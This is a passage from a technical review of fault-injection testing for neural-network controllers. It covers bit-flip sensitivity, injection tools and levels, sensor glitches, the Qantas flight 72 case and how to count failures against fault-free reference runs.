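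*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three language models on 13 tasks, running each question ten times with one bit flipped at a random location in each run. Accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. On yes-or-no questions, for example, the models' average accuracy fell from 83.7% without faults to 79.5% when the flip hit an activation while the model was computing the first output word.

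The location of the most fragile layers varies between networks. Bires and colleagues injected all 9.4 million faults possible in their set-up into the activations of ResNet8 and found the first three layers among the most vulnerable. In the language models Huang and colleagues tested, the last three or four blocks of layers were the most sensitive, because few later layers remained to dampen the error. The difference was modest. On a set of science questions, one model scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with flips in any of its first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with flips in the last three.

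Within a block, layers that condense many values into fewer ones amplified errors, and layers that expand them diluted errors. In the last block of the same model, a flip in the condensing layer lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%.

Two other studies also found large differences between layers. *SANAI* (2026) found that a few early or narrow layers were fragile in every network tested. These layers held few of the weights, and the large late layers were robust. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) added random noise to one layer at a time and found that sensitivity differed more than tenfold between the layers of a language model. A tester who samples layers evenly may therefore learn little about the few most sensitive ones.

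### How long the error lasts

How long a bit flip lasts matters in a neural network, as it did in the engine controller, where a flip in the stored state did far more harm than one in the command because it lasted longer.

| Place of the flip | How long it can affect the output |
|---|---|
| Activation | One inference |
| Queued action | Until the machine has carried it out or received a new plan |
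| Attention cache | As long as the network uses the stored entry |
| Recurrent memory | Until the error has faded or someone resets the memory |
| Weight | Every inference until someone reloads the weight |

Testers have to choose how long a flipped weight stays in place when they set up a campaign. The fault injection tool PyTorchALFI, presented in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023), can keep the flip for one image, a batch of images or a whole test set. If the tester restores the weight after each image, the test measures the immediate damage but not the effect of driving for an hour with a corrupted network.

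In Huang and colleagues' results, whether flipped weights or flipped activations did more harm depended on how long the fault lasted. When a model wrote computer code, which takes hundreds of steps, flips in activations while it read the prompt lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%. Flips in weights, which stayed wrong throughout the answer, lowered it to 38.2%. On the yes-or-no questions, which are decided by a single output word, flips in weights during that one step had little effect. Accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 79.5% for flipped activations. A controller runs its network again in every cycle, so a flipped weight can do harm many times.

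A recurrent network carries some activations from one cycle to the next. In a simple case, the new memory is 0.9 times the old memory plus a contribution from the current input. An error of 1 in the memory shrinks to 0.35 after ten cycles and below 0.1 after 22. If the factor were 1, the error would never fade. Training sets these factors, so engineers may not know how long an error will last until they measure it.

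Language models and related robot controllers store intermediate results for the words or images they have already processed. This attention cache saves them from repeating the calculation, but if a bit flip corrupts an entry, every later step that reads it uses the wrong value. Some servers also share one cached copy of a common instruction among many users. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) reports that a single flip in a shared copy can change many later answers without making them look broken.

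A robot can also store an error in actions it has planned but not yet carried out. A vision-language-action policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) describes how such a policy can predict a chunk of several future actions at once. If a robot carries out 50 actions per second and calculates a new chunk only after 50 of them, an activation error in one inference can affect its movements for a full second. During that second, the network cannot use new camera images to correct the error.

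### Differences from hand-written control code

In the engine controller, the processor detected some flips because they made the program use an invalid memory address. Neural network inference is mostly multiplication and addition, and a corrupted weight or activation is still a number that the processor can multiply. Under the usual settings, even infinity or NaN doesn't stop the program. Fewer flips therefore trigger a hardware exception than in the engine controller, and more of the flips that have an effect cause silent data corruption.

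Testers can look for some of these errors with tools such as PyTorchALFI, which can record every infinity and NaN during a run. The code that organises the arithmetic can still crash like any other program. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues describe how one fault in a graphics processor's scheduler can corrupt the work of 32 parallel threads at once. A test that only flips single bits in weights would miss this kind of error.

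Testers of conventional controllers could also take their failure criteria from a specification, as they did for the aircraft-arresting system. No specification gives the correct label for every pixel in every street scene, so testers often compare the faulty network's output with the output of its own fault-free run, which may itself be wrong. The fault-free U-Net mislabelled about 3% of the pixels in its test images, so some of the changes the team counted as errors may have been corrections.

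A bit flip can change a network's output without making it wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped the sign bit or the top mantissa bit of a cached value and checked whether each changed answer was still correct. With the mantissa flip, 59% of the changes on a set of trivia questions turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 2.3% on a set of programming tasks. The sign flip gave almost the same figures. A different answer to a programming task can still be right because such tasks have many correct solutions, while a trivia question usually has only one. Similarly, if a flip makes a controller take a slightly different path around an obstacle, the new path may be just as safe as the original.

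Even the reference run may not be exactly repeatable, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The order can affect the sum because computers round after every floating-point addition. In the 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The differences are usually tiny, but a tester could mistake one for the effect of a fault.

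Language models often pick each word at random from several likely candidates. Huang and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely word, so that the same prompt gave the same answer. Tests of a robot policy that samples its actions need a similar precaution, or enough fault-free runs to measure the normal variation.

The effect of a flip also depends on the input far more than it did in the engine controller. Suppose a network gives an object a score of 5.0 for "pedestrian" and 1.0 for "shadow". A fault that adds 0.3 to the shadow score doesn't change the classification. If the original scores are 2.1 and 2.0, the same fault changes the classification from pedestrian to shadow. Engineers say that an input with scores this close lies near a decision boundary.

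Experiments support this. In the tests of Tiny YOLO, faults in every layer were more likely to be unsafe when the input was one particular photograph of the seven, a crowded scene with several horses. In one faulty run on that photograph, the network's only detection was a sheep. Yamamoto and Matsuura likewise found that the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes answered incorrectly even without a fault. A test that uses only easy inputs will therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

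### Natural tolerance of faults

Most single flips in these experiments did little or no harm, which supports the argument from redundancy. Only one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, and the deepest layers of the U-Net contributed so little that nearly all flips there were harmless, except those that produced NaN.

A network can still fail often when only a small share of flips are harmful, because it has so many bits. The U-Net in 32-bit form has almost a billion bits of parameters. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, that would be about a million bits, more than 400 times the 2,250 that the engine-controller campaign covered in total. If both memories had the same rate of flips per bit, the network would fail more often than the engine controller, even if every one of those 2,250 bits were harmful.

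Redundancy is also uneven across parameters. Thousands of weights may contribute to recognising a road, but one γ scales a whole feature map and one bias can determine the predicted class. Random flips rarely hit such parameters, but an attacker can search for them. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an attack that made a quantised image classifier malfunction by flipping 13 selected bits out of 93 million.

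Engineers often remove redundancy to make a network fit on a small computer. The same team pruned its U-Net, deleting 99% of the parameters with almost no loss of accuracy. The average flip then did more damage, because a larger share of the remaining parameters mattered. But the pruned network also has only a hundredth as many bits. At the team's assumed rate of 20 FIT per megabit, the full network in 8-bit form would suffer a flip about once in 200,000 hours and the pruned one about once in 20 million hours. (The paper gives five flips per hour for the full network, which is apparently too high by a factor of a million.) Pruning can therefore make a network less robust to each flip and still reduce how often it fails.

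Ruospo and colleagues conclude that networks "cannot be considered inherently robust", and the evidence supports this. They also warn that results do not carry over from one network to another, and that even updating the weights could change them. For example, retraining could move a γ from 0.9 to 1.1, and a flip that used to produce a very large number would then produce NaN.

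## Choosing which hardware faults to inject, and at what level

Most experiments in the previous section flipped one bit in one weight or activation. A particle or a voltage dip disturbs a circuit, which may then change one number, hundreds of numbers or none, or stop the program. Testers can expose the real chip to particles, corrupt a simulation of its circuits, alter the results of single instructions, or change the network's numbers directly. Each of these methods is faster than the one before it but leaves out more of the hardware.

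### Particle beams

In a beam test, engineers run the network on the real chip while particles strike it. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues did this with neutrons and two Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Their beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level, so an hour in the beam corresponds to more than 100,000 years of normal use. They tested each network for at least 24 hours. They kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two particles would rarely disturb the same run, since this would almost never happen in normal operation.

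The beam strikes every circuit in its path, including ones the manufacturer has not documented. It also causes crashes, which outnumbered silent data corruption in every configuration the team tested. The balance between the two depends on the chip. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports that protons aimed at a TPU, Google's accelerator for neural networks, mainly caused silent data corruption in its logic and on-chip memory. In either case, the testers see little more than the output. They cannot choose where a particle strikes, repeat a fault or follow it through the chip.

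A campaign may also yield very few events. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, irradiated a small Linux board that classified images with a ResNet-20 network. In about 93 minutes of monitored beam time they recorded nine events, of which seven interrupted the program and two produced wrong classes. In the longer wrong-class event, the accelerator labelled 39 images in a row as birds, although the test images included no birds. The answers arrived at the usual pace, one every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the system log and memory test showed nothing unusual. A machine acting on those answers would have had wrong information for about 0.9 seconds, and the error might have lasted longer without the team's scheduled reload of the accelerator.

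Two events are too few to give a reliable rate, since they are compatible with a true average anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 per campaign of this size. All nine events happened while a wider beam covered the board's main memory as well as the processor. But those runs also came later, when the board had absorbed more radiation, so the team could not conclude that the memory was the cause.

A beam is the right choice when engineers need a failure rate for the finished computer, or a check on a simulation.

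### Circuit models

Chip designers describe a circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL) as registers and the logic that updates them at each clock tick. In an RTL simulation, a tester can flip any register at any tick and trace the resulting error. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) gives this as the reason for simulating an accelerator instead of irradiating one.

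The drawback is simulation time. *Thales* (2022, unrelated to the aircraft supplier) describes an exhaustive test of one small convolutional layer, covering every bit of every register in every clock cycle. The test took 2.629 billion simulations and 216,000 processor hours. Each fault took only 0.3 seconds, but a useful network has many layers, most of them far larger. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate that simulating a single configuration of their matrix multiplication tests would take 480,000 hours.

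Engineers can shorten simulation time by loading the hardware design into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can configure. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) reports 217 inferences per second for a whole ResNet-18 network on an FPGA emulator, compared with 5.8 simulations per second for two layers in software.

Both methods require the chip's design, which makers of commercial GPUs rarely publish. Testers also tend to inject one fault per inference, and *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) objects that this misses faults that accumulate during operation. Circuit models suit teams designing an accelerator who must decide which registers to protect. They can also supply realistic error patterns for faster tools.

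### Instructions

NVBitFI, a tool for Nvidia GPUs, modifies a program's machine code so that one instruction produces a wrong result. LLFI does the same to the intermediate code that a compiler generates before machine code. With either tool, the program runs on a real processor, so a wrong memory address can crash it as a real fault would.

Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, made 115,000 instruction-level injections in about 250 GPU hours, or one every eight seconds. Instruction-level tools cannot inject faults into the scheduler that distributes work across the GPU, or into the buffers between its memories. A tester can only imitate the effects of faults there, and has to learn those effects from a beam test or a circuit model. Instruction-level injection suits a finished GPU program, particularly when crashes matter or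 when the program uses libraries whose source code is not available.

### Tensors

A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weights or activations of one layer. PyTorchFI, TensorFI and MRFI corrupt these numbers from within the software that runs the network. To corrupt an activation, PyTorchFI and MRFI use a hook, a function that the software calls when a layer finishes. The hook changes the activation before the next layer receives it.

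Injecting faults in software adds little run time. In tests reported in *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a run took 87.94 seconds with an injected fault and 86.83 seconds without one. But software tools leave out the chip itself. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that they cannot reproduce a corrupted program counter, a corrupted instruction to move data between memories, or a disturbance to data in transit.

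The tensor-level model closely matches one real fault, a bit flip in unprotected memory that holds the weights. If the memory has error-correcting codes, however, the hardware would repair the kind of single-bit flip that the tester injects, and the remaining faults would come from the processor's logic.

Tensor-level tools are the practical choice for comparing network designs, searching for sensitive layers and running very large numbers of tests. Huang and colleagues found that MRFI produced trends similar to those from a simulator that models an accelerator's architecture. But both flipped bits in activations, so the comparison does not show that bit flips are the right errors to inject.

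### One fault and many wrong numbers

Injecting faults at different levels gives different results partly because accelerators use the same number or control signal for many calculations. A systolic array is a grid of small units. In each clock cycle, a unit multiplies an activation by a weight, adds the product to a running total and passes its inputs to its neighbours.

*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola et al., 2026) studied an array of eight rows and eight columns in which weights travel from left to right, so a flipped weight can corrupt the results of all eight units in its row if the flip occurs in the first column, but only one if it occurs in the last. Another signal makes a unit take over the running total of the unit above. If a fault switches this signal on during a calculation, that unit and all the units below it get wrong totals. One flip in the top row can therefore corrupt a whole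 column of results, whereas a tensor-level tool would usually change a single value.

GPUs show similar patterns. For example, a scheduler fault can corrupt a group of 32 threads at once. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues examined matrix products corrupted by neutron strikes and found single wrong numbers, wrong rows or columns, wrong rectangular blocks and scattered errors. In most cases, one particle had corrupted more than one number.

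The team then tried to reproduce the beam results with NVBitFI, using four fault models: a flipped bit in one instruction's result, a random value in its place, random values in all 32 threads of a group, and zeros in all 32. For the object detector YOLOv3, a mixture of the four produced a similar share of critical errors to the beam, where a critical error is one that changed the detected objects. Single bit flips alone produced fewer critical errors than the mixture, by a factor of 3.5 with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 with 32-bit numbers.

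This is good evidence against relying on single-bit flips for GPUs. The close match with the beam results is less convincing, because the team used only video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam tests for the injections.

A single particle often changes several bits of one number. In Hari and colleagues' neutron tests, about three quarters of the errors in integer additions were single bit flips, but none of the errors in floating-point multiply-add instructions were. A neural network's computation consists largely of these multiply-add instructions. The tests recorded few events, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

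Hari and colleagues combined the beam measurements with their injections in a formula. In simplified form it is

rate of silent data corruption = s × sum of (f × r × p)

The sum runs over every type of instruction and every kind of error in its result. Here f is the share of the program's instructions that belong to the type, r is the rate at which particles cause the error, p is the probability that the error changes the program's output, and s accounts for how many instructions the chip executes per clock cycle. The team measured r with the beam and estimated p from the injections. Using r alone assumes that every error changes the output (p = 1). The team found that using either the beam or the injections alone could overestimate the rate.

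*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed error patterns from a gate-level simulation of an Nvidia data-centre GPU, which took over three million simulator hours. About half of the corrupted values became zero. Fewer than 40% of the rest differed from the correct value in just one bit, and the wrong values often recurred at regular intervals in memory. Only 1% of all corrupted values were infinity or NaN, so a monitor that checks for these would miss most wrong values, though a single NaN among thousands of errors is enough to reveal a fault.

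The team proposes that software tools draw their errors from these measured patterns. However, the team injected permanent faults, and transient ones may produce a different mix of errors. The many zeros appeared because the output memory contained zeros at the start and some faults prevented the GPU from writing to it. In a controller that reuses its memory, the same fault could leave the previous cycle's results in place, which would look far more plausible than zeros.

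### Combining circuit and software simulation

ENFOR-SA avoids most of the computing time of circuit simulation by simulating only the part of the calculation that contains the fault. PyTorch runs the network as usual up to the chosen layer. The tool then sends one small block of that layer's activations and weights to an RTL simulation of the systolic array, flips a bit there, and returns the result to PyTorch, which completes the inference.

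Tonetto and colleagues tested ENFOR-SA on ten image classifiers with 8-bit weights, injecting nearly 42 million faults. On average, it was only 6% slower than injection in software alone. Simulating the first layer of ResNet50 entirely at the circuit level took 5.86 seconds with the array isolated and an hour and 16 minutes with the full chip. Across all array sizes, simulating the isolated array was 569 times faster on average.

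They counted a fault as critical if it changed the predicted class.

| Network | Critical faults, software only | Critical faults, ENFOR-SA |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| Mean of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% |

Software-only injection overestimated the share of critical faults about fivefold on average, because it leaves out faults that disappear inside the array, for example when the hardware multiplies a wrong weight by zero. Dividing every result by five would not correct this, because the factor varies by model. It was 11 for DeiT-T and 1.6 for GoogLeNet. DeiT-T is nearly four times as fragile as MobileNetV2 by the software figures, but slightly less fragile by ENFOR-SA's.

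On GPUs, by contrast, single bit flips produced too few critical errors. The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of a fault. Tonetto and colleagues started with bit flips in registers, many of which never change a value visible to software, whereas Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues started with instructions that had already delivered wrong results. A tensor-level test can therefore overstate how many faults reach the software and understate the size of each error.

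ENFOR-SA covers the array but not the memories, data transfers or controllers around it. Its results exactly matched those of another circuit-level tool, which confirms the injection method, but Tonetto and colleagues did not compare them with beam test results.

### The 2024 comparison of injection levels

The choice of level can also change which protection looks best. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) tested three image classifiers with and without three protections that limit activations. The researchers injected permanent faults, in which a bit of a GPU register or arithmetic unit is stuck at 0 or 1, and compared the results with those from bit flips in the networks' tensors. To make the comparison fairer, they counted how often the stuck bit had changed a value and used a similar error rate at the tensor level.

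Critical errors reached 31% with instruction-level injection but never exceeded 10% with single bit flips in weights. The tensor-level tests also missed all crashes, which made up as much as 47.5% of outcomes when the fault was in a register. The instruction-level campaign took about 96 hours and the tensor-level one about three, but they ran on different machines, so these times cannot be used to compare the tools' speed.

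For MobileNetV2, at the higher of the two error rates tested, the accuracies were:

| Protection | Bit flips in weights | Stuck bits in arithmetic units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 34.3% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 72.5% | 49.1% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 81.6% | 60.6% |
| Ranger | 69.4% | 68.5% |

An engineer choosing a protection by accuracy would pick Swap ReLU6 from the tensor-level test but Ranger from the instruction-level test. When Esposito and colleagues rank the protections by critical errors instead, their results section puts Swap ReLU6 first at the tensor level and Adaptive Clipper first at the instruction level, but their conclusion reverses the two. The evidence that the levels disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking. The percentages also do not carry over to transient faults, because a stuck bit can corrupt every calculation that uses it, while a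 transient fault may corrupt only one.

### Rare upsets and bit error rates

Many tensor-level studies set a bit error rate, the fraction of bits assumed to be corrupted at the same time, instead of injecting single flips. This fault model suits chips that run at low voltage to save energy, where some memory cells no longer hold their bits reliably. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) cites several studies that simulate such errors to weigh accuracy against energy use.

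A bit error rate of 10^−5 sounds small. For a network with 25 million 8-bit weights, it means

25,000,000 × 8 × 10^−5 = 2,000 flipped bits

all present at once. At 20 FIT per megabit, the rate that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues assumed for their U-Net, particles would flip one bit in this memory about every 250,000 hours. It would take some 57,000 years to collect 2,000 flips, provided nobody reloaded the weights in the meantime.

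If one bit in 1,000 is harmful when flipped alone, a test with one random flip per run fails in 0.1% of runs. With 2,000 random flips per run in the same network, the chance of hitting at least one harmful bit is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. Using the 86% figure as the risk from a particle strike would overestimate that risk several hundredfold, while using the 0.1% figure to approve a low-voltage chip would underestimate the chip's risk.

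At a very low bit error rate, such as 10^−9, the same network has 0.2 flipped bits per run on average. Because a run can't contain a fraction of a flip, MRFI draws the number of flips for each run from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. About 82% of runs contain no flip, so a tester who reports unchanged accuracy at this rate has mostly measured the fault-free network.

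### What a test report must state

"Random bit flips" could describe almost any of these tests, so a report has to specify the full fault model if another team is to repeat the test. A report on a steering network might include the following description.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Level and tool | Tensor level; PyTorchFI, with its version number |
| Network and number format | The exact weight file; 8-bit weights with one scale factor per layer, 32-bit biases |
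| Possible locations | Weights of all convolutional layers; no biases |
| Choice of location | Every bit equally likely |
| Change | One flipped bit in one weight |
| Start and duration | A random control cycle; until the end of the run |
| Number of faults | One per run |
| Active protections | No error-correcting codes |
| Inputs | Named recordings, with their order and the random seed |
| Outcome | Steering angle more than 2 degrees from the reference run; crashes counted separately |

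Small layers receive many more flips per weight if every layer is equally likely to be hit than if every bit is, and some small layers are especially fragile. The description of the number format also needs more detail than "8-bit". Huang and colleagues complain that many earlier studies did not make clear how they had quantised their networks, and that this biased the results.

The safest way to make faults repeatable is to save the list of them. PyTorchALFI, the tool by Gräfe and colleagues, generates all faults before the run and stores the layer, position and bit of each one in a file. A second file records the values before and after each change. Another team can load the first file and inject identical faults into a modified network. The inputs also need to be repeatable. Memon and colleagues logged which images they used but set no fixed random seed, so nobody can regenerate the image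 order from the procedure alone.

Memon and colleagues also recommend three rules for counting. First, consecutive wrong outputs from one corrupted state should count as one event, so their 39 wrong "bird" outputs count as one failure. Second, each event rate should be calculated only over the time when testers could have seen the event. They had usable class records for only 62 of their 92 blocks of inferences, so they reduced the particle count for output errors accordingly. Third, the report should name the action that restored normal operation, such as a restart or a reload, without treating it as proof of where the fault was.

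## Adding sensor glitches, and measuring errors that need no fault

A transient fault can also affect a learned component through its inputs. Electrical interference may corrupt a measurement on its way to the computer, or an overloaded processor may deliver a camera frame late. The network then calculates correctly with bad data. Testers can imitate such glitches by altering the network's inputs, without changing its weights or modelling the chip.

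### Rules for injecting a glitch

Let x(t) be the correct input at time t and x′(t) the input that the controller receives. A glitch begins at time t₀ and lasts d seconds, and at all other times x′(t) = x(t). Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, list formulas for eight kinds of sensor fault, including spikes, stuck values, lost messages and delays. Adapted to brief glitches, and with a rule for misalignment added, they look like this:

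| Glitch | x′(t) during the glitch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | x(t) + m | Speed reads 50 km/h too high for one cycle |
| Frozen frame | x(t₀) | Camera repeats one image for 0.5 seconds |
| Dropped frame | Nothing, or zeros | Image is missing or black |
| Delay | x(t − τ) | Image is 0.2 seconds old |
| Misalignment | x(t) rotated by an angle θ | Camera view turns by 2° for one second |

Testers should convert the magnitudes m, τ and θ into distances relevant to the machine's operation. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 72 km/h is 4 metres further on than the image shows. If an object is 40 metres away, a rotation of 2° shifts it sideways by 40 × sin 2°, or about 1.4 metres.

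A report also has to say what "delay" means, because testers implement it in different ways. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) tests a small vehicle's driving network in simulation with a constant image delay of up to 300 milliseconds. The vehicle never left its route, though on the most sensitive route its error grew from 2.5 to about 12 centimetres. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead delays the output, keeping the previous command for a set time after the network has computed a new one. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) freezes the input for a number of cycles and then replays what the controller missed. A constant delay is the mildest of these in one respect, because a delay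 that starts during the run makes the scene jump back in time when it starts and forward when it ends.

An error's duration can matter more than its magnitude. *ADPerf* (2025), a study of slow processing in self-driving software, describes a case where the computer dropped so many frames that the tracking program lost obstacles. The program deletes an obstacle once it has gone undetected for over a second. When the obstacle reappears, it has no recorded history, so the software predicts its path badly and has to replan repeatedly, and the car freezes. In such a system, a gap of 0.9 seconds may have no effect while one of 1.1 seconds stops the car.

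When a fault is injected also matters. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tests robot arms that use two cameras by blacking out or freezing one camera and leaving the other inputs unchanged. It uses separate sets of reference runs for faults present from the start of a task and faults that begin after the gripper has closed, because a robot that already holds the object has less of the task left to fail.

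### How false values passed the filter on Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330 that pitched down off the coast of Western Australia in 2008 had a filter against exactly this kind of bad data. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains how it worked. The aircraft had three air data units, each of which supplied a value for the angle of attack, and the flight-control computers processed them as follows:

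1. They compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value for over a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. They normally used the average of values 1 and 2, and limited how fast this average could change.
3. If value 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, they kept the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the current average once, without the comparison in step 3 and without the rate limit.

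A single short spike had no effect because it was over before step 4. A sensor stuck at a wrong value had no effect either, since step 1 excluded it after one second. But if a short spike started the waiting period and another was present when the period ended, the false value went directly into the control calculation.

On the flight, unit 1 sent 50.6° when the true angle was about 2.3°, so the average was about 26°. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall. Airbus reproduced the movement in a simulation where the second spike lasted 0.4 seconds past the waiting period. The rate limit then slowed the return to the correct value, and the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

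During the design, Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. It also had a simulation tool that let engineers inject false sensor values, but its tests lacked the right pattern of spikes. Suppose a tester injects pairs of spikes, each 0.4 seconds long, and starts the second at a random time within ten seconds of the first. The second spike is present at the critical moment in 0.4 / 10 = 4% of pairs, so about 75 pairs would have a 95% chance of exposing the flaw, while no number of single spikes would expose it. The fault model should therefore include the number of glitches and the interval between them, along with their magnitude and duration.

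ATSB believes that the unit's processor attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, so the false values were probably not bit flips in a measurement. Testers could also replace one signal with the current value of a different one. The trigger for the malfunction is unknown. ATSB found too little evidence to say whether a particle was involved, so SIDC goes too far in stating that the investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely. The unit worked normally again after a restart.

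### Sensor delays on a conventional vehicle model

Airbus's engineers had to think of the dangerous patterns themselves. Abboush and colleagues tried to automate part of that work by having large language models read safety requirements and choose which sensors to disturb. The best model, GPT-4o, chose correctly for about 96% of the sensor requirements. A test engineer still decided when to inject the fault.

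The team then ran the faults in real time on a test bench that connected a real control unit to simulations of a petrol engine and a car. The language model only selected tests, and the system under test was conventional. With a delay in the accelerator pedal signal, the car behaved acceptably for the first 120 seconds, but between 175 and 375 seconds the engine speed deviated enough from the reference run to violate the requirements. The fault was the same, so the driving situation must have made the difference.

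In another test, the team combined a delayed engine-speed signal with a stuck pedal signal. The car went wrong after about 170 seconds, settled between 190 and 230 seconds, and then went wrong again, so a test ending at 230 seconds would have recorded a recovery. These are individual examples rather than failure rates, and the faults lasted far longer than a typical transient glitch.

### Why a network is a different test

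Engineers can work out on paper which spikes will pass a conventional filter, because they chose its thresholds, and they can also predict the effect of those spikes. In the cruise control described at the beginning, a speed reading that is 50 km/h too high changes the first term of the command by 50 × A, whatever the traffic. With the same error in its input, a network's output may stay the same in one situation and change a great deal in another.

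A spike or a black image may also lie outside the training data. Training fits a network's outputs to its training examples, but it does not determine what the network should do with a speed of 600 km/h if no example comes close. The network still outputs a number, which may look like an ordinary steering angle.

A frozen frame causes a different problem, because the image itself is normal. A network that processes one frame at a time cannot distinguish an old frame from a new one. Its steering command would have been right half a second ago, and a range check on the angle would accept it.

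Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, uses the term "silent failure" for a system that acts with apparent confidence on a false picture of the world. This is broader than silent data corruption, since every calculation may be correct. Or, who founded a company in this field, gives the example of a warehouse robot with the stopping distance

v × τ + v² / (2a) + margin

The robot, moving at a speed v of 1.2 m/s with a reaction time τ of 0.25 seconds and braking at 1.6 m/s², needs 0.95 metres to stop with a margin of 0.2 metres. If it has one metre, driving on is safe. A glitch that delays its data by another 0.2 seconds raises the requirement to 1.19 metres, so the same plausible command becomes unsafe.

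A network can also appear robust because it hardly uses the input that the tester disturbs. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, noise in the arm's reported position left the success rate at 93%. The policies apparently relied on their cameras, and the low-level controller still had the true joint positions.

Training against one kind of disturbance also does not protect against others. Additional training on altered images raised one policy's success rate with a turned camera from 70% to 87%, but made almost no difference when the robot's movements were rotated relative to the commands. Another policy succeeded 96.8% of the time with such calibration errors and 97.6% without them. It outputs target positions rather than small steps, so the robot can keep correcting towards the target, whereas errors in a series of steps can add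 up. LIBERO-RIG concerns errors in a robot's set-up rather than brief glitches, but whether a policy outputs target positions or small steps should also affect how quickly a robot recovers from a glitch.

### The fault-free error rate

All these comparisons need the rate at which the learned component fails without any fault, and that rate can be high. *FlashDrive* (2026) presents a faster version of a learned driving model and tests both versions on 100 simulated driving clips. With no fault injected, the original had a collision rate of 0.19 and an off-road rate of 0.41.

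Suppose a tester briefly freezes the camera in every clip and measures a collision rate of 0.21. If the reference rate without the freeze is 0.19, the freeze appears to have added two collisions per 100 clips. A tester who didn't know the reference rate could wrongly attribute all 21 to the freeze.

The fault-free reference runs must use the same network and the same scenarios as the faulty runs. The faster version in *FlashDrive* had a collision rate of 0.15, so comparing faulty runs of that version with fault-free runs of the original could wrongly suggest that a fault prevents crashes. The choice of scenarios matters as much, because faults do most harm on inputs that are already difficult. Car-safety standards treat errors that occur without a fault separately, as insufficient performance, but both kinds of error appear in the same test results.

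### Counting runs when the reference is wrong

For each scenario, the tester runs the system once with the fault and once without, and applies the same failure criterion to both. "Right" here means that the run met the criterion, for instance by avoiding a collision, and not that it matched the reference. The following counts are invented, for 1,000 scenarios:

| Case | Runs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
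| Both right | 780 | The system coped with the fault |
| Only the faulty run wrong | 40 | New failure |
| Only the reference run wrong | 20 | The fault happened to avoid a failure |
| Both wrong | 160 | The system fails here anyway |

The error rate is (20 + 160) / 1,000 = 18% without the fault and (40 + 160) / 1,000 = 20% with it, a net increase of two percentage points. But the fault changed the outcome of 60 runs (6%), and it caused errors in 40 of the 820 runs that would otherwise have had none (4.9%).

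The 20% describes how risky the system is while the fault is present, and the 4.9% describes how often the fault ruins a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The net figure can be misleading, because a fault that causes 200 new failures and happens to prevent 200 others has a net effect of zero even though the system is clearly not robust to it. Testers should therefore publish all four counts.

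When both runs are wrong, the fault may still have made things worse, for example by turning a scrape at 5 km/h into a crash at 50 km/h, so testers should also record severity. When only the reference run is wrong, the fault has moved the car onto a slightly different path that happened to be free, without repairing anything.

Discarding every scenario in which the reference fails leaves a clean comparison, but it removes the hardest scenarios and makes the system look better than it is.

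Random variation can also produce new failures, so testers need a second set of fault-free runs if the simulation or network is not exactly repeatable. If 35 of the 1,000 scenarios go from right to wrong between the two fault-free sets, the 40 new failures in the table are only weak evidence that the fault caused any of them.

### Injecting a network's typical mistakes

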